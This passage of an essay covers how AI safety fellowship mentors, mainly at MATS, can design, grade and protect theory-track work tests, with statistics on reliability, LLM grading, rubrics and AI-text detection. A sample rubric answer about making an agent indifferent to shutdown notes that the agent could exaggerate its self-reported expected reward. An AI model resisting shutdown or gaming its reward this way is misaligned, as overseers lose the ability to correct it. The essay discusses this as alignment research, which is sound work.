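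MATS has also changed the length of its general application. The winter 2026 applicant spent four hours on it. For the next round, MATS (2026) shortened it and told applicants to expect one to two hours. For winter 2027, MATS asked applicants to set aside "a few hours", or more for several tracks.

### What a longer task adds

Longer tests give steadier scores because lucky and unlucky moments partly cancel out. The research-taste test from summer 2026 presented a fictional scenario about nanobots and asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. The following round's test asked them to propose hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to do first, and it took the autumn applicant about an hour and a half.

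The summer test had two separately scored parts. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two scores among 394 people. If the parts are equivalent, the second works like a retake of the first, so this correlation is also the reliability of one part.

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how a test's reliability changes with its length. If one part has reliability r, a test of k such parts has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With two parts and r = 0.64, the reliability is 1.28/1.64, or about 0.78.

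A test's validity grows only with the square root of its reliability. Doubling the test time raises reliability from 0.64 to 0.78, so validity rises by about 10%, since the square root of 0.78/0.64 is about 1.10. If one part correlated 0.30 with later research quality, both parts together would correlate 0.33 with it. Adding a third part would raise the correlation only to about 0.34.

This assumes that the two parts measure the same ability equally well and that their errors are independent, and neither assumption is certain. Both parts belonged to one test, so an applicant who misread the scenario or had a headache could have done badly on both. The correlation would then overstate the reliability of each part, and a second part with a new scenario would add more than 10%. But if the parts tested partly different skills, the reliability of each could be higher than 0.64, and the full test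 would also cover more of what mentors care about.

The MATS analysis gives inconsistent advice on whether to keep both parts. It first calls the overlap "not enough to drop one outright" and suggests tightening the grading instead. Three points later, it recommends considering a single part because the second seems to add little. The MATS overview of all the analyses recommends one part without qualification.

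Including the second part or leaving it out are both reasonable, depending on how much the time is worth. If each part takes 45 minutes, the second took the 394 applicants almost 300 hours in total. A 10% gain hardly justifies that in an early stage, where the aim is only to remove weak candidates. With 20 finalists, the second part would take 15 hours in total, and a mentor might well want it.

Theory tasks may gain more from extra length because they probably start from lower reliability. Suppose a single proof problem has a reliability of 0.3, since much depends on whether the applicant sees the trick. Adding a second problem of the same kind would raise reliability to 0.46 and increase validity by about 24%. Two one-hour problems on different subjects are therefore likely to rank applicants better than one two-hour problem.

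The formula only covers adding more material of the same kind, though, and some abilities don't appear at all in a short task. An applicant who has six hours can propose a definition, find a case that breaks it and start again from a different idea. A mentor won't see that in any number of half-hour problems. This is the best argument for a long task, but it holds only if applicants use the time that way. Asking for abandoned attempts, as Hebbar did, would help the mentor find out whether they did.

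### Who gives up, and what payment changes

Long unpaid tasks are hardest on people with jobs, children or exams. They also discourage people who doubt their chances, whether or not the doubt is justified. Mentors never see the people who are put off, so they can easily conclude that the length does no harm.

Some mentors may want a task to put people off. Nanda tells readers that they probably shouldn't apply if his application doesn't sound fun, and someone who hates 12 hours of research would dislike 12 weeks of it. This works if the task mainly deters people who wouldn't enjoy the research, but badly if it deters people with better uses for their time, many of whom will be strong candidates.

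An experiment in Ethiopia found a problem of the second kind. In *The Selection of Talent*, Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021) showed that an employer could attract more talented applicants by paying them a small sum to apply. They estimated that applying was costly, and more so for abler jobseekers. They attribute the difference to dynamic selection, meaning, roughly, that able people with low application costs get jobs sooner and leave the pool. In a second experiment, local recruiters underestimated how much the payment would help.

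J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* describes a study involving 4,689 jobseekers and a clerical vacancy in Addis Ababa. A research fellowship in Berkeley is a very different job, and its applicants aren't mostly unemployed. Still, a good postdoc has plenty of other things to do with 20 hours, so more able applicants could well give up more by applying there too. Nobody appears to have tested this on fellowship applicants.

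Paying applicants for a long task costs less if it comes late, when fewer applicants remain. The Center on Long-Term Risk pays about £44 an hour for its test, more than the roughly £28 an hour its fellows earn if they work 40 hours a week. At that rate, paying all 200 applicants in the illustration for two hours would cost £17,500, while paying only the 20 finalists for six hours would cost £5,250. ARC also paid for its day-long work sample in 2022. For its residency, a separate program, MATS invites shortlisted applicants to an interview or a paid work test. Nanda pays for the five-week phase but apparently not for the 12-hour test before it.

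Paying applicants also gives mentors a reason to shorten long tasks, because the mentors bear the cost. But payment doesn't free up a weekend for someone with small children. A generous deadline, or permission to do the task in several sittings, may help such applicants more than the money.

Prizes like those Hebbar and Soares offered do less to compensate applicants for their time, since most entrants get nothing. If an applicant thinks they have a 2% chance of winning $5,000, the prize is worth $100 to them on average. Applicants who underrate their ability will value it at less, and they are often the people a mentor is trying to encourage.

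Feedback is another way to give rejected applicants something in return for their work. Writing comments for 180 people at ten minutes each would take a mentor 30 hours, which is rarely realistic. A page on the most common mistakes, sent to everyone after the deadline, takes perhaps two hours to write. The mentor can then write individual comments for only the 19 rejected finalists, which adds about three hours.

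### Sharing questions across streams

Applicants' workload also depends on how many streams they apply to. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* sets no limit on applications within the tracks an applicant has reached, although each successful applicant gets only one offer, based on both sides' rankings. The autumn applicant recalls official advice that applying to more streams doesn't help much, but applied to nine anyway and now recommends three to five. The application for one stream that didn't particularly appeal to them took about 1,000 words.

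MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers 1,059 people from summer 2026:

| Streams applied to | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream | Average central score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 5.5% | 1.29 |
| 3–5 | 246 | 18.7% | 1.37 |
| 6–10 | 292 | 17.5% | 2.07 |
| 11–15 | 142 | 26.8% | 2.32 |
| 16–20 | 78 | 29.5% | 2.67 |
| More than 20 | 82 | 23.2% | 2.51 |

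People who applied to more streams did better, but they also already had higher scores. When MATS's regression uses both to predict who gets ranked, the number of streams is the stronger predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.28 compared with 0.19 for the score. This is at odds with MATS's conclusion that the number of streams makes little difference once the score is taken into account.

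That doesn't prove more applications cause more success. Confident people with good records may apply more widely, and the central score, which MATS designed for empirical work, would miss much of what makes a theorist strong. But the figures don't justify telling people that extra applications are nearly useless. The clearest jump is between one or two streams and three to five, which fits the autumn applicant's advice. Some applicants will apply to many more whatever anyone advises, so mentors can help by making each further application less work.

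Programs can reduce the time applicants spend on tests by sharing questions. If five theory streams each set a two-hour task, someone applying to all five spends ten hours. If the streams agree on one two-hour task and each add a 20-minute question, the same person spends three hours and 40 minutes. Programs can also share results. Astra accepted the winter applicant's coding score and references from MATS, so the applicant didn't have to take a second two-hour test.

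If all five streams share one task, an applicant who has a bad day or gets an unsuitable problem fails with all of them at once, whereas separate tasks would give that person five chances. Theory streams also look for fairly different things, so Butlin might learn almost nothing about a philosopher interested in moral status from a proof about learning agents that suits Demski. The streams could instead offer the same three problems and let each applicant choose one, with each mentor stating beforehand which of the three they will accept.

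## Grading the answers

A language model may grade applicants before any mentor reads their answers, as in MATS's central review in summer 2026. MATS hasn't published how the theory streams then divided the reading, or whether a second person read any answers.

### Grading by language model

MATS also used its first-screen model to generate recommendations to each stream on whether to advance or reject each applicant, and the streams could see these recommendations. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 of them with the streams' decisions. Streams ranked an applicant in 257 cases, and the model's recommendation had been to advance the applicant in 251 of these (97.7%).

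That result is less impressive because the model recommended advancing 91% of all applicants, and advancing 91% at random would have caught about 91% of the people whom streams ranked. Streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants the model recommended, barely more than the 2.8% they ranked overall. The model's rejections were more informative, since streams ranked only 6 of the 803 applicants it rejected, although its advice may have discouraged some streams from ranking them.

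The table below gives the model's advice for six theory streams. It also shows how closely a stream's order of preference followed MATS's central score, according to MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*

| Stream | Model advised advancing | Model advised rejecting | Stream ranked | Rank correlation with central score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | 49 | 11 | 13 | 0.15 |
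| ARC | 177 | 10 | 6 | -0.52 |
| Richard Ngo | 80 | 0 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland | 216 | 29 | 7 | 0.00 |
| Patrick Butlin | 114 | 19 | 2 | not given |
| Paul Riechers and Adam Shai | 240 | 1 | 6 | not given |

These streams ranked none of the 70 people the model rejected. If the model had rejected applicants at random, the streams would have ranked about four of those 70, so it can probably identify some applicants whom a theory mentor won't want. But it rejected nobody for Ngo's stream, so Ngo made all the rejections there.

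The correlations are very weak evidence. Each comes from between 5 and 13 people, too few to distinguish any of the correlations from zero, and MATS designed the central score for empirical applicants. Even for those applicants, the score is less predictive than it looks. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for predicting who gets ranked, but this includes people who didn't reach the streams because of their scores. Among those who did reach the streams, the AUC is 0.68.

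Models can also grade essays. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how a summer undergraduate research program at Purdue University used GPT-5.2 to grade about 1,200 statements of purpose. The model scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six criteria, which took under five hours and cost $25. One coordinator then went through the results in about four hours. Recruiting and coordinating human graders used to take weeks.

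Aggarwal and colleagues consider human review essential, but four hours of review for 1,200 applicants averages only 12 seconds each. The coordinator started with the highest totals, so people near the bottom probably got even less. The models' scores also varied most for low-scoring statements. Totals from three OpenAI models differed on average by about 2 points or less when GPT-5.2 gave a statement at least 13 points out of 18, and by 4 or more when it gave fewer than 10. A program that copies this arrangement should have someone read a random sample of the low-scoring statements in full.

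A theory mentor needs a grader that can judge ideas, which models seem to be weaker at. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most of the models did no better than chance. The proposals were empirical and written by a model, so the figures could be quite different for people's answers to theoretical questions.

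Two of the weaknesses matter for admissions. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered its prompt. According to the LessWrong post on *TASTE*, Fable 5 correctly judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it correctly judged only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Answers to a selection question also share a prompt. However, the researchers were instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered its prompt, and a mentor does care about that, so this weakness may do less harm in admissions.

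*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) recommends using models to replace or assist human graders who aren't experts. Mentors in agent foundations are experts, so this is not a reason for them to hand over the grading. A model could still grade the answers too, and the mentor could reread any answer where the two grades differ widely. Mentors who want to test a model first can use LMCA, a set of conceptual arguments with expert ratings, which *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers on request.

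### What theory mentors have published

Theory mentors' published criteria are mostly broad. According to MATS, ARC wants "mathematical maturity", while Murfet and Hoogland want theorists who have already done research in a field such as mathematics or theoretical physics.

These criteria describe people, so a grader still has to work out what they look like in an answer. The mentors do not appear to have published a grading scale, weights or a marked sample answer, and neither do Kosoy, Hebbar or Soares for the problems they set. The most explicit public grading rules, ALTER's points system and ARC's test by counterexample, both come from contests.

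Lee Sharkey, who leads interpretability research at the company Goodfire, is more specific than most. His stream is in the theory track, though it also involves a lot of engineering. The criteria in MATS's *Lee Sharkey* include:

- science background, meaning signs that a candidate can think scientifically and can run research projects or help with other people's
- quantitative skills, including advanced mathematics that interpretability researchers haven't used much yet but might
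- engineering skills, such as enough experience with Python and the relevant libraries
- safety research interests, judged by how deeply the candidate knows the literature and whether their chosen directions fit a well-developed account of how the work would help
- conscientiousness, meaning the likelihood that they will bring a project to a "completed-enough state"

Sharkey calls this an indicative guide and "not a score sheet". In his previous cohort, he chose people with varying strengths, some outstanding in one respect and others good all round, and he thinks it worked quite well. Selecting by total score can't ensure that kind of mix, because the top scorers may all have the same strength. A mentor can still score each criterion separately and then choose people whose strengths differ.

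A written answer also reveals little about some of these qualities. The CV shows engineering experience, and a former supervisor can judge conscientiousness better than someone reading an essay can. Before grading, the mentor should decide which criteria to assess from the answers and use other evidence for the rest.

### A procedure for reading the answers

The mentor should write the criteria and two sample answers, one weak and one good, before reading any applications. Otherwise the first impressive answer tends to become the standard for the rest. At Purdue, an earlier rubric included qualities such as "contagious enthusiasm". Aggarwal and colleagues replaced these with observable criteria, such as whether applicants mention both their interest in science and their motivation to continue. The model's scores became more consistent and easier for the coordinator to check. The model also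 received about three marked examples at each of three levels.

The first draft of the criteria will probably need changes, as Purdue's did once staff saw how the model applied it. The mentor can try the draft on five answers, revise it, and then grade those five again along with the rest.

The next step is to hide names and CVs from the grader, which a colleague can do by giving each answer a number. A grader who has just read an impressive CV may be kinder to the answer, and the mentor would then count the CV twice. The research-taste test that MATS gave empirical applicants provides some indirect evidence for judging the answer separately from the CV. Its scores were almost unrelated to the scores from the application materials, yet the two predicted streams' rankings about equally well, so a mentor learns more from both than from either alone.

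Hiding names won't always conceal who wrote an answer. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a description of an unusual project can identify its author, and agent foundations is a small field. The mentor should still score every answer before reading any CVs.

Graders should read everyone's answer to the first question before starting on the second. This makes it harder for a brilliant first answer to raise the score of a mediocre second one. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single overall factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in mentors' ratings of admitted fellows across four criteria. A similar effect may be partly responsible, though fellows who are good at one thing may also be good at the others. Graders should also reshuffle the answers for each question so that nobody is always read last, when tired graders may be harsher or less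 careful.

A second reader should grade a sample without seeing the first reader's scores. With 100 answers, the sample might be 20 chosen at random, plus any near the cut-off. Baig and colleagues recorded ten researchers discussing why they had scored proposals differently, and sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
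| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A second reader can catch misreadings and missing knowledge, which together make up about a quarter of these disagreements. The mentor can prevent some arguments about weight by settling the weights beforehand. Different expectations are harder to resolve, and probably more common in theoretical work, where nobody can run an experiment to find out who is right.

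In their first scores, two researchers who had rated the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After each person had discussed the proposals with a partner, their agreement with researchers outside that discussion was 68% for judgments they felt strongly confident about, but 49% across all judgments. Graders should therefore record how confident they are, and someone with more relevant knowledge should reread the answers they are unsure about.

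A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. More time might well have improved agreement, but ten minutes is about what a mentor with a hundred answers can spare for each, so similarly low agreement is a realistic risk when grading work tests.

Graders should write a sentence explaining each score and quote the passage it depends on. Purdue required its model to do this and to give one point for and one point against the applicant. Aggarwal and colleagues considered the quotations the most valuable part of the design for human review, because the coordinator could check a passage instead of rereading the whole statement. A second reader can use a colleague's notes the same way once both have finished scoring. The notes also make it quicker to write a page of common mistakes for rejected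 applicants.

### A rubric for an open question

The example rubric below is for questions with no known answer, such as the diamond problem. Calibration means being as confident as the evidence justifies.

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | States an aim but no method | Describes a method but leaves out a step it needs | Another person could apply the method to a new case |
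| Difficulties noticed unprompted | Mentions none | Names general difficulties | Gives a case in which this proposal fails |
| Response to own counterexample | Ignores it or has none | Offers a repair | Tests the repair or explains why such repairs fail |
| Calibration | Sounds equally sure of everything | Admits that some claims are guesses | Separates what it has shown from what it is guessing |
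| Relevance | Answers a different question | Drifts away from the question | Keeps to the question throughout |

Suppose a mentor asks how to design an agent that doesn't care whether people switch it off. One applicant writes:

> Aligning the agent with human values will ensure that it accepts shutdown. We should combine several layers of oversight, including audits and careful reward design, so that it never gains an incentive to resist. Deception and unfamiliar situations are possible challenges, but robust training should address them. The agent will then be safe to switch off.

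Another writes:

> If people press the switch, I would give the agent the reward it expected to earn by carrying on. If it expected 10, it gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by stopping people from pressing the switch. But then it won't look after the switch. If a repair lowers its reward by 1, the agent does better by letting the switch rust. I could add a reward of 2 for keeping the switch working, but then it might stop people from fitting a better one. I'm fairly sure the first reward works, but I don't know how to fix the second.

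The first answer gets 0 for concreteness because it never explains what would remove the incentive to resist. It gets 1 for difficulties because the ones it names, deception and unfamiliar situations, are general. It gets 0 for responding to a counterexample because it doesn't include one, and another 0 because it states its conclusion as confidently as everything else. It gets 1 for relevance because most of the answer would fit any question about safe AI. The total is 2 out of 10.

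The second answer gets full marks for difficulties because the rusting switch is a case in which this particular proposal fails. It also gets full marks for testing its own repair, for calibration and for relevance. The score for concreteness is more debatable. The numbers are easy to follow, but the applicant doesn't explain who works out what the agent expected to earn, and an agent that reported its own figure could exaggerate it. A grader who noticed this omission would give 1, for a total of 9, while one who didn't might give 2.

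The rubric also has faults. Applicants who find no counterexample lose marks on two criteria for the same omission. And if the question asks how the proposal could fail, as Hebbar's did, the answer to that part doesn't count as unprompted, so the grader can give marks on the second criterion only for difficulties beyond the one requested.

### When to trust an overall impression

The second answer may not be original, despite its score of 9. Compensating an agent for being switched off is an old idea in alignment research, and a well-read applicant could have remembered it.

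Suppose a third applicant argues that the agent should care about the switch. People press it for a reason, so an agent unsure what they want should treat the press as information and stop willingly. This applicant has rejected the question and described no method, so a strict grader would give low marks for relevance and concreteness. The mentor might still find it the most interesting of the three answers. Researchers have published versions of this idea too, but someone who reached it alone would have done valuable work that the rubric doesn't reward.

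The best argument for grading by overall impression is that a mentor who writes criteria in advance can only include the kinds of good answer they have thought of, and in theoretical research the most useful answer may change the question. Observable criteria can also reward applicants for mentioning something even if they say nothing intelligent about it.

However, the researchers who agreed only 53% of the time in the study by Baig and colleagues were giving overall scores. According to The Scientist's *Using Data to Hire High-Impact Faculty*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman also distrusted intuitive judgments from casual interviews and advised hiring committees to ask a few questions about each of several traits. A mentor may also think an answer is original only because they haven't read its source.

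One compromise is for the mentor to use an overall impression to advance applicants but never to eliminate them. After scoring the criteria, the mentor could send up to two people to the next stage regardless of their total scores, with a written reason for each. If 20 people reach that stage, two mistaken choices waste little time. The mentor can also compare these applicants' later work with everyone else's, which would be impossible if the impression had affected the scores.

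### When two graders disagree

Suppose two graders mark the same 20 answers as pass or fail. They pass the same 6 and fail the same 10. Each passes 2 that the other fails, so they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Each grader passes 8 answers, or 40%, and fails 60%. If they were passing answers at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both would fail it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

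κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 20 answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

The correction matters most when few people pass. Suppose each grader passes only 2 of the 20 answers, with no overlap, so they agree on no one to admit. Their raw agreement is still 80%, because both fail the other 16. But chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is about -0.11.

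In the first example, the graders should regrade the four answers on which they split, after each has read the other's reasons and checked the quoted passages. This will usually resolve the disagreement if one of them misread an answer or didn't know an important result. They should keep the original scores, because kappa only measures the reliability of grades given independently.

Some disagreements will remain because the graders value different things. If both find the same gap in a proof but only one considers it serious, the mentor should decide how much such gaps count, add that decision to the rubric, and check any other answers it affects. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement and leave the next similar answer's score to chance.

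If the graders still can't agree and the next stage takes little time or money, they can let all four applicants through, so that ten people advance instead of eight. That isn't possible for the final places, where an interview question about the disputed passage would help more than a third opinion on the same text.

If the 20 were a random sample from 100, the four splits suggest that a second reader would probably disagree with the first on about 16 of the 80 answers that only one person has read. The second reader can't look at all of these, but should at least read the ones just above and below the cutoff.

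### Combining the scores

If a mentor adds up scores on several criteria, the exact weights may not matter much. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested this on 480 empirical applicants. The weights MATS chose by judgment gave an AUC of 0.674 for predicting who got ranked, and equal weights gave 0.675. Weights fitted to the streams' choices reached 0.710, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and fitted weights tend to perform better on the data they were fitted to than on new data.

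Choosing between adding and multiplying can matter more. Under Demski's rule, which multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill, three applicants with the same total can end up with different scores:

| Philosophy | Mathematics | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 27 |

Multiplying the scores favours balanced applicants because an extra point in the weaker skill adds more to the product. If the first applicant's mathematics score rose from 3 to 4, the product would rise from 27 to 36, the same as the balanced applicant's. Raising the philosophy score from 9 to 10 would increase it only to 30. Favouring balance suits Demski's kind of research, where the same person may have to decide which assumptions make sense and then prove what follows from them.

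Multiplying scores also magnifies grading errors in the weaker skill. If the first applicant's 3 in mathematics could be off by a point either way, the product could be anywhere from 18 to 36. The same error in the balanced applicant's mathematics score gives a range of 30 to 42. When a mentor multiplies scores, the second reader therefore helps most by checking each applicant's lower score.

The result also depends on where the scale starts. If every score is raised by 10 points, the products become 247, 256 and 247, and the balanced applicant's lead shrinks from a third to about 4%, though the applicants haven't changed. The rule therefore makes sense only if zero means having none of the skill, and a mentor who uses it should define zero before grading.

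Demski doesn't apply the rule strictly, since his MATS page allows for people who are excellent in one skill and have little or none of the other. A strict product would rule most of them out. An applicant with 10 in philosophy and 1 in mathematics would get 10, behind someone with 4 in both, who would get 16. A mentor could first consider each applicant with a 9 or 10 in either skill individually, then rank the rest by the product. Some applicants with one strong skill might do well alongside a fellow with the opposite strength.

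## Dealing with answers written by AI

MATS labelled 24 of the research-taste answers from summer 2026 "Cheated", for misuse of AI tools. The scores alone would not have given them away, as these figures from MATS show:

| Label | Answers | Mean score | Invited | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
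| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 12% |

If streams had ranked the 24 at the rate for the top grade, they would have ranked about 11 instead of three, so the label probably counted against people. MATS doesn't explain how it identified the 24, and nobody outside can tell how many AI-written answers it missed. The test's AUC of 0.634 includes the 24. They had high scores but streams ranked few of them, so the AUC without them is probably a little higher.

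MATS also ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-generated. By question, the share ranged from 7% for one of the writing samples to 51% for a question on technical governance. This breakdown includes no questions specific to theory, so the rate for those is unknown.

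On the question that most people answered, streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answers Pangram flagged as AI-written and 9.7% of those whose answers it rated as human-written. Reviewers may have marked down AI writing, or the AI-written answers may have been worse. MATS can't tell which, and recommended a more explicit policy.

MATS now forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or work test permits it. It monitors for such use and may disqualify people for it. But the rule covers only writing, so an applicant in theory could get a proof from a model, understand it and write it up unaided without breaking the rule. Mentors should state whether applicants may use a model to find a proof, check one or search the literature.

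### What models can do by late 2026

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In October 2026, about thirty experts graded the systems' answers to ten such problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven within 24 hours and without human help, for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that combines several models, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on a freely downloadable model solved none.

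*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that the solution to a "solved" problem may still contain minor errors that are easy to correct. Astra was also weaker at placing its work in the literature. Reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten answers.

In the same month, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372. A computer has checked complete proofs for 42%, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

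Few applicants could solve problems like these in an afternoon, so mentors should assume that a model can do any well-specified proof problem they would set as a take-home task, including part one of the trap problem. Summaries of published papers are also vulnerable, even when certain terms are banned, because a model can avoid those terms at least as easily as a person can. So are open questions with well-known partial answers, such as the diamond problem.

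There is much less evidence about how well AI chooses questions and definitions. *First Proof* (2026), the project's founding paper, limits its test to the final stage of research, when mathematicians already understand the question and the framework. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to check that each formal statement expressed the real problem and judge whether the result mattered.

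No published study appears to measure how well models answer conceptual selection questions, so a mentor who sets a conceptual essay because models "can't do philosophy" is relying on a guess. In the proposal-comparison study by Baig and colleagues, models were worse judges than researchers, but judging a proposal isn't the same as writing one. The 24 flagged answers suggest that applicants using AI can score very well when asked to evaluate a research direction. However, this is a small sample from an empirical test, and MATS doesn't report how much of each answer a model wrote.

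### How Anthropic kept redesigning a take-home test

Employers have had the same problem with programming tests. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that Hume wrote for hiring engineers to make Anthropic's models run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up code on a simulated chip, and could use AI. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024.

By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude, and Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume found the point in the task where Opus 4 started to do poorly and began a new two-hour version there. That version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in the same two hours.

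Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume was reluctant, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because the engineers use AI at work. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But candidates typically spend half the time understanding the problem, and Hume feared that their best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

Hume then tried a hard problem from his own job. Opus 4.5 seemed to get stuck, but solved it when given more thinking time. Engineers elsewhere had struggled with similar problems, so the model's training data probably included plenty of relevant material. He finally succeeded with a set of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, which candidates must solve using as few instructions as possible. Early scores correlated with the quality of candidates' past work, though Hume regrets that the puzzles are less like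 the job.

Theory mentors can copy Hume's method more easily than his puzzles. They can try a task on strong models, give the models plenty of time, and avoid problems that many people have already worked on. Dividing the task into independent parts also makes luck less important. But Hume can score a program by counting its instructions, which wouldn't work for a definition. Models are also strongest on well-specified problems, and an invented formal system with exact rules would be one. His account dates from January 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

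### Banning AI and using a detector

In 2026, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, enforced a ban on AI-written papers that argue for a position. People had to write these papers substantially themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram, an AI-text detector, divides a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and judges each one. It flagged every window in 28% of the 969 submissions.

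The organisers worried that such large windows could hide passages written by people, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. They then rejected 178 papers and asked for evidence of compliance for another 123.

This caution let more AI writing through. The organisers tested both settings on ten papers generated by ChatGPT. With the large windows, all ten scored at least 90%, which was enough for rejection without other evidence. Only seven did with the smaller windows. In another small test, Pangram never flagged passages in which AI had written only the last 20% or less. The last fifth of an answer to a selection question could contain its main idea.

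False accusations seem to be rare, at least for prose. NeurIPS found that Pangram flagged less than half the text in each of 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT existed. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle found that Pangram rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human-written. Even with no errors in 278 texts, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. If 1,300 honest applicants each wrote three answers, a 1% rate would mean about 39 false flags, while the 0.1% that NeurIPS cites as an upper limit from audits would mean about four.

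MATS warns that the risk is greatest for non-native English speakers who use AI to edit their work. In NeurIPS's test, Pangram didn't flag proofreading or light copy-editing, but the test used only ten text samples.

Short answers are riskier to judge. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief, reports that error rates rise slightly on short passages. In the same study, a free detector misclassified between 30% and 78% of human writing, so the choice of software matters a great deal. deBoer's *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* describes an essay that Pangram rated entirely human, even though it rated one section entirely AI-written and parts of that section human. A 300-word answer may fill only one window, the stretch of text a detector scores at a time, so one such rating could decide someone's application.

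A detector also can't detect when an applicant has taken an idea from an AI and put it in their own words. This is the more serious failure for a theory test, because a mentor cares more about who found the proof than about who wrote the sentences. A flag is a good reason to ask the applicant about the answer, but not enough to reject them.

### Watching applicants or questioning them afterwards

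Supervising applicants while they work without a model establishes who did the work. It also favours people who stay calm and, like any short task, those who think quickly. Hume prefers take-home tasks partly because nobody is watching. He also admits that Anthropic's live questions aren't AI-resistant, so seeing an applicant's face on a video call isn't enough to rule out AI use.

A mentor needs 20 hours to spend an hour with each of 20 finalists. If the finalists instead all work on the same written problem at the same time, one colleague can supervise the whole group, though time zones may make that difficult.

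A conversation about the submitted answer takes less time. Talking to 20 finalists for 15 minutes each takes five hours. A software engineering course at Northeastern University reserves the right to interview students to check that they understand everything they submitted. For the trap problem, the interviewer could check this by asking the follow-up question about N actions.

An applicant who has spent an evening studying a proof written by a model may still do well. This shows that they can understand the proof, which is worth something, but not that they could have found it. As with research proposals, applicants should have their text in front of them.

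### Allowing AI and asking for a record

Mentors can instead permit AI and grade what the applicant does with it. The mathematics department at the London School of Economics tells students that assignments allowing AI largely test whether they can tell if the output is sensible and correct it when it isn't. Nanda's instructions for his 12-hour task in 2025 included advice on using language models for research.

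If a model's first answer is already excellent, the applicant has little to correct. Applicants who can pay for more computing power also have an advantage, as the gap between Astra's seven solutions and ProofCouncil's nine suggests. A mentor can remove much of that advantage by giving everyone the same AI-written draft to improve, though some applicants will still use a better model.

It may also be hard to tell whose ideas are in the result. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers of First Proof couldn't always tell in their first round how much the AI had done and how much the mathematicians guiding it had contributed.

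A record of the work can help. Carleton College's *Using LLMs on the Final* lets students consult models during a take-home exam if they list the prompts, the models and the parts of the answer affected. NeurIPS was stricter with the 123 groups of authors. It asked them for a document history with one version from before they used AI and another from just after, and they had to show that the AI had added no new substance.

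Such a record is good evidence, but someone who thinks on paper or while walking won't have one, and a dishonest applicant can ask a model to invent plausible drafts and failed attempts. Before applicants start, mentors should ask them to keep a record, and should accept photographs of handwritten notes. If the record is missing, mentors should talk to the applicant, as they would if a detector had flagged the answer.

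### A redesigned task: finding the flaw in an argument

A mentor could also give applicants an argument that looks like a model's work and ask what is wrong with it. The following is an illustration that nobody is known to have set:

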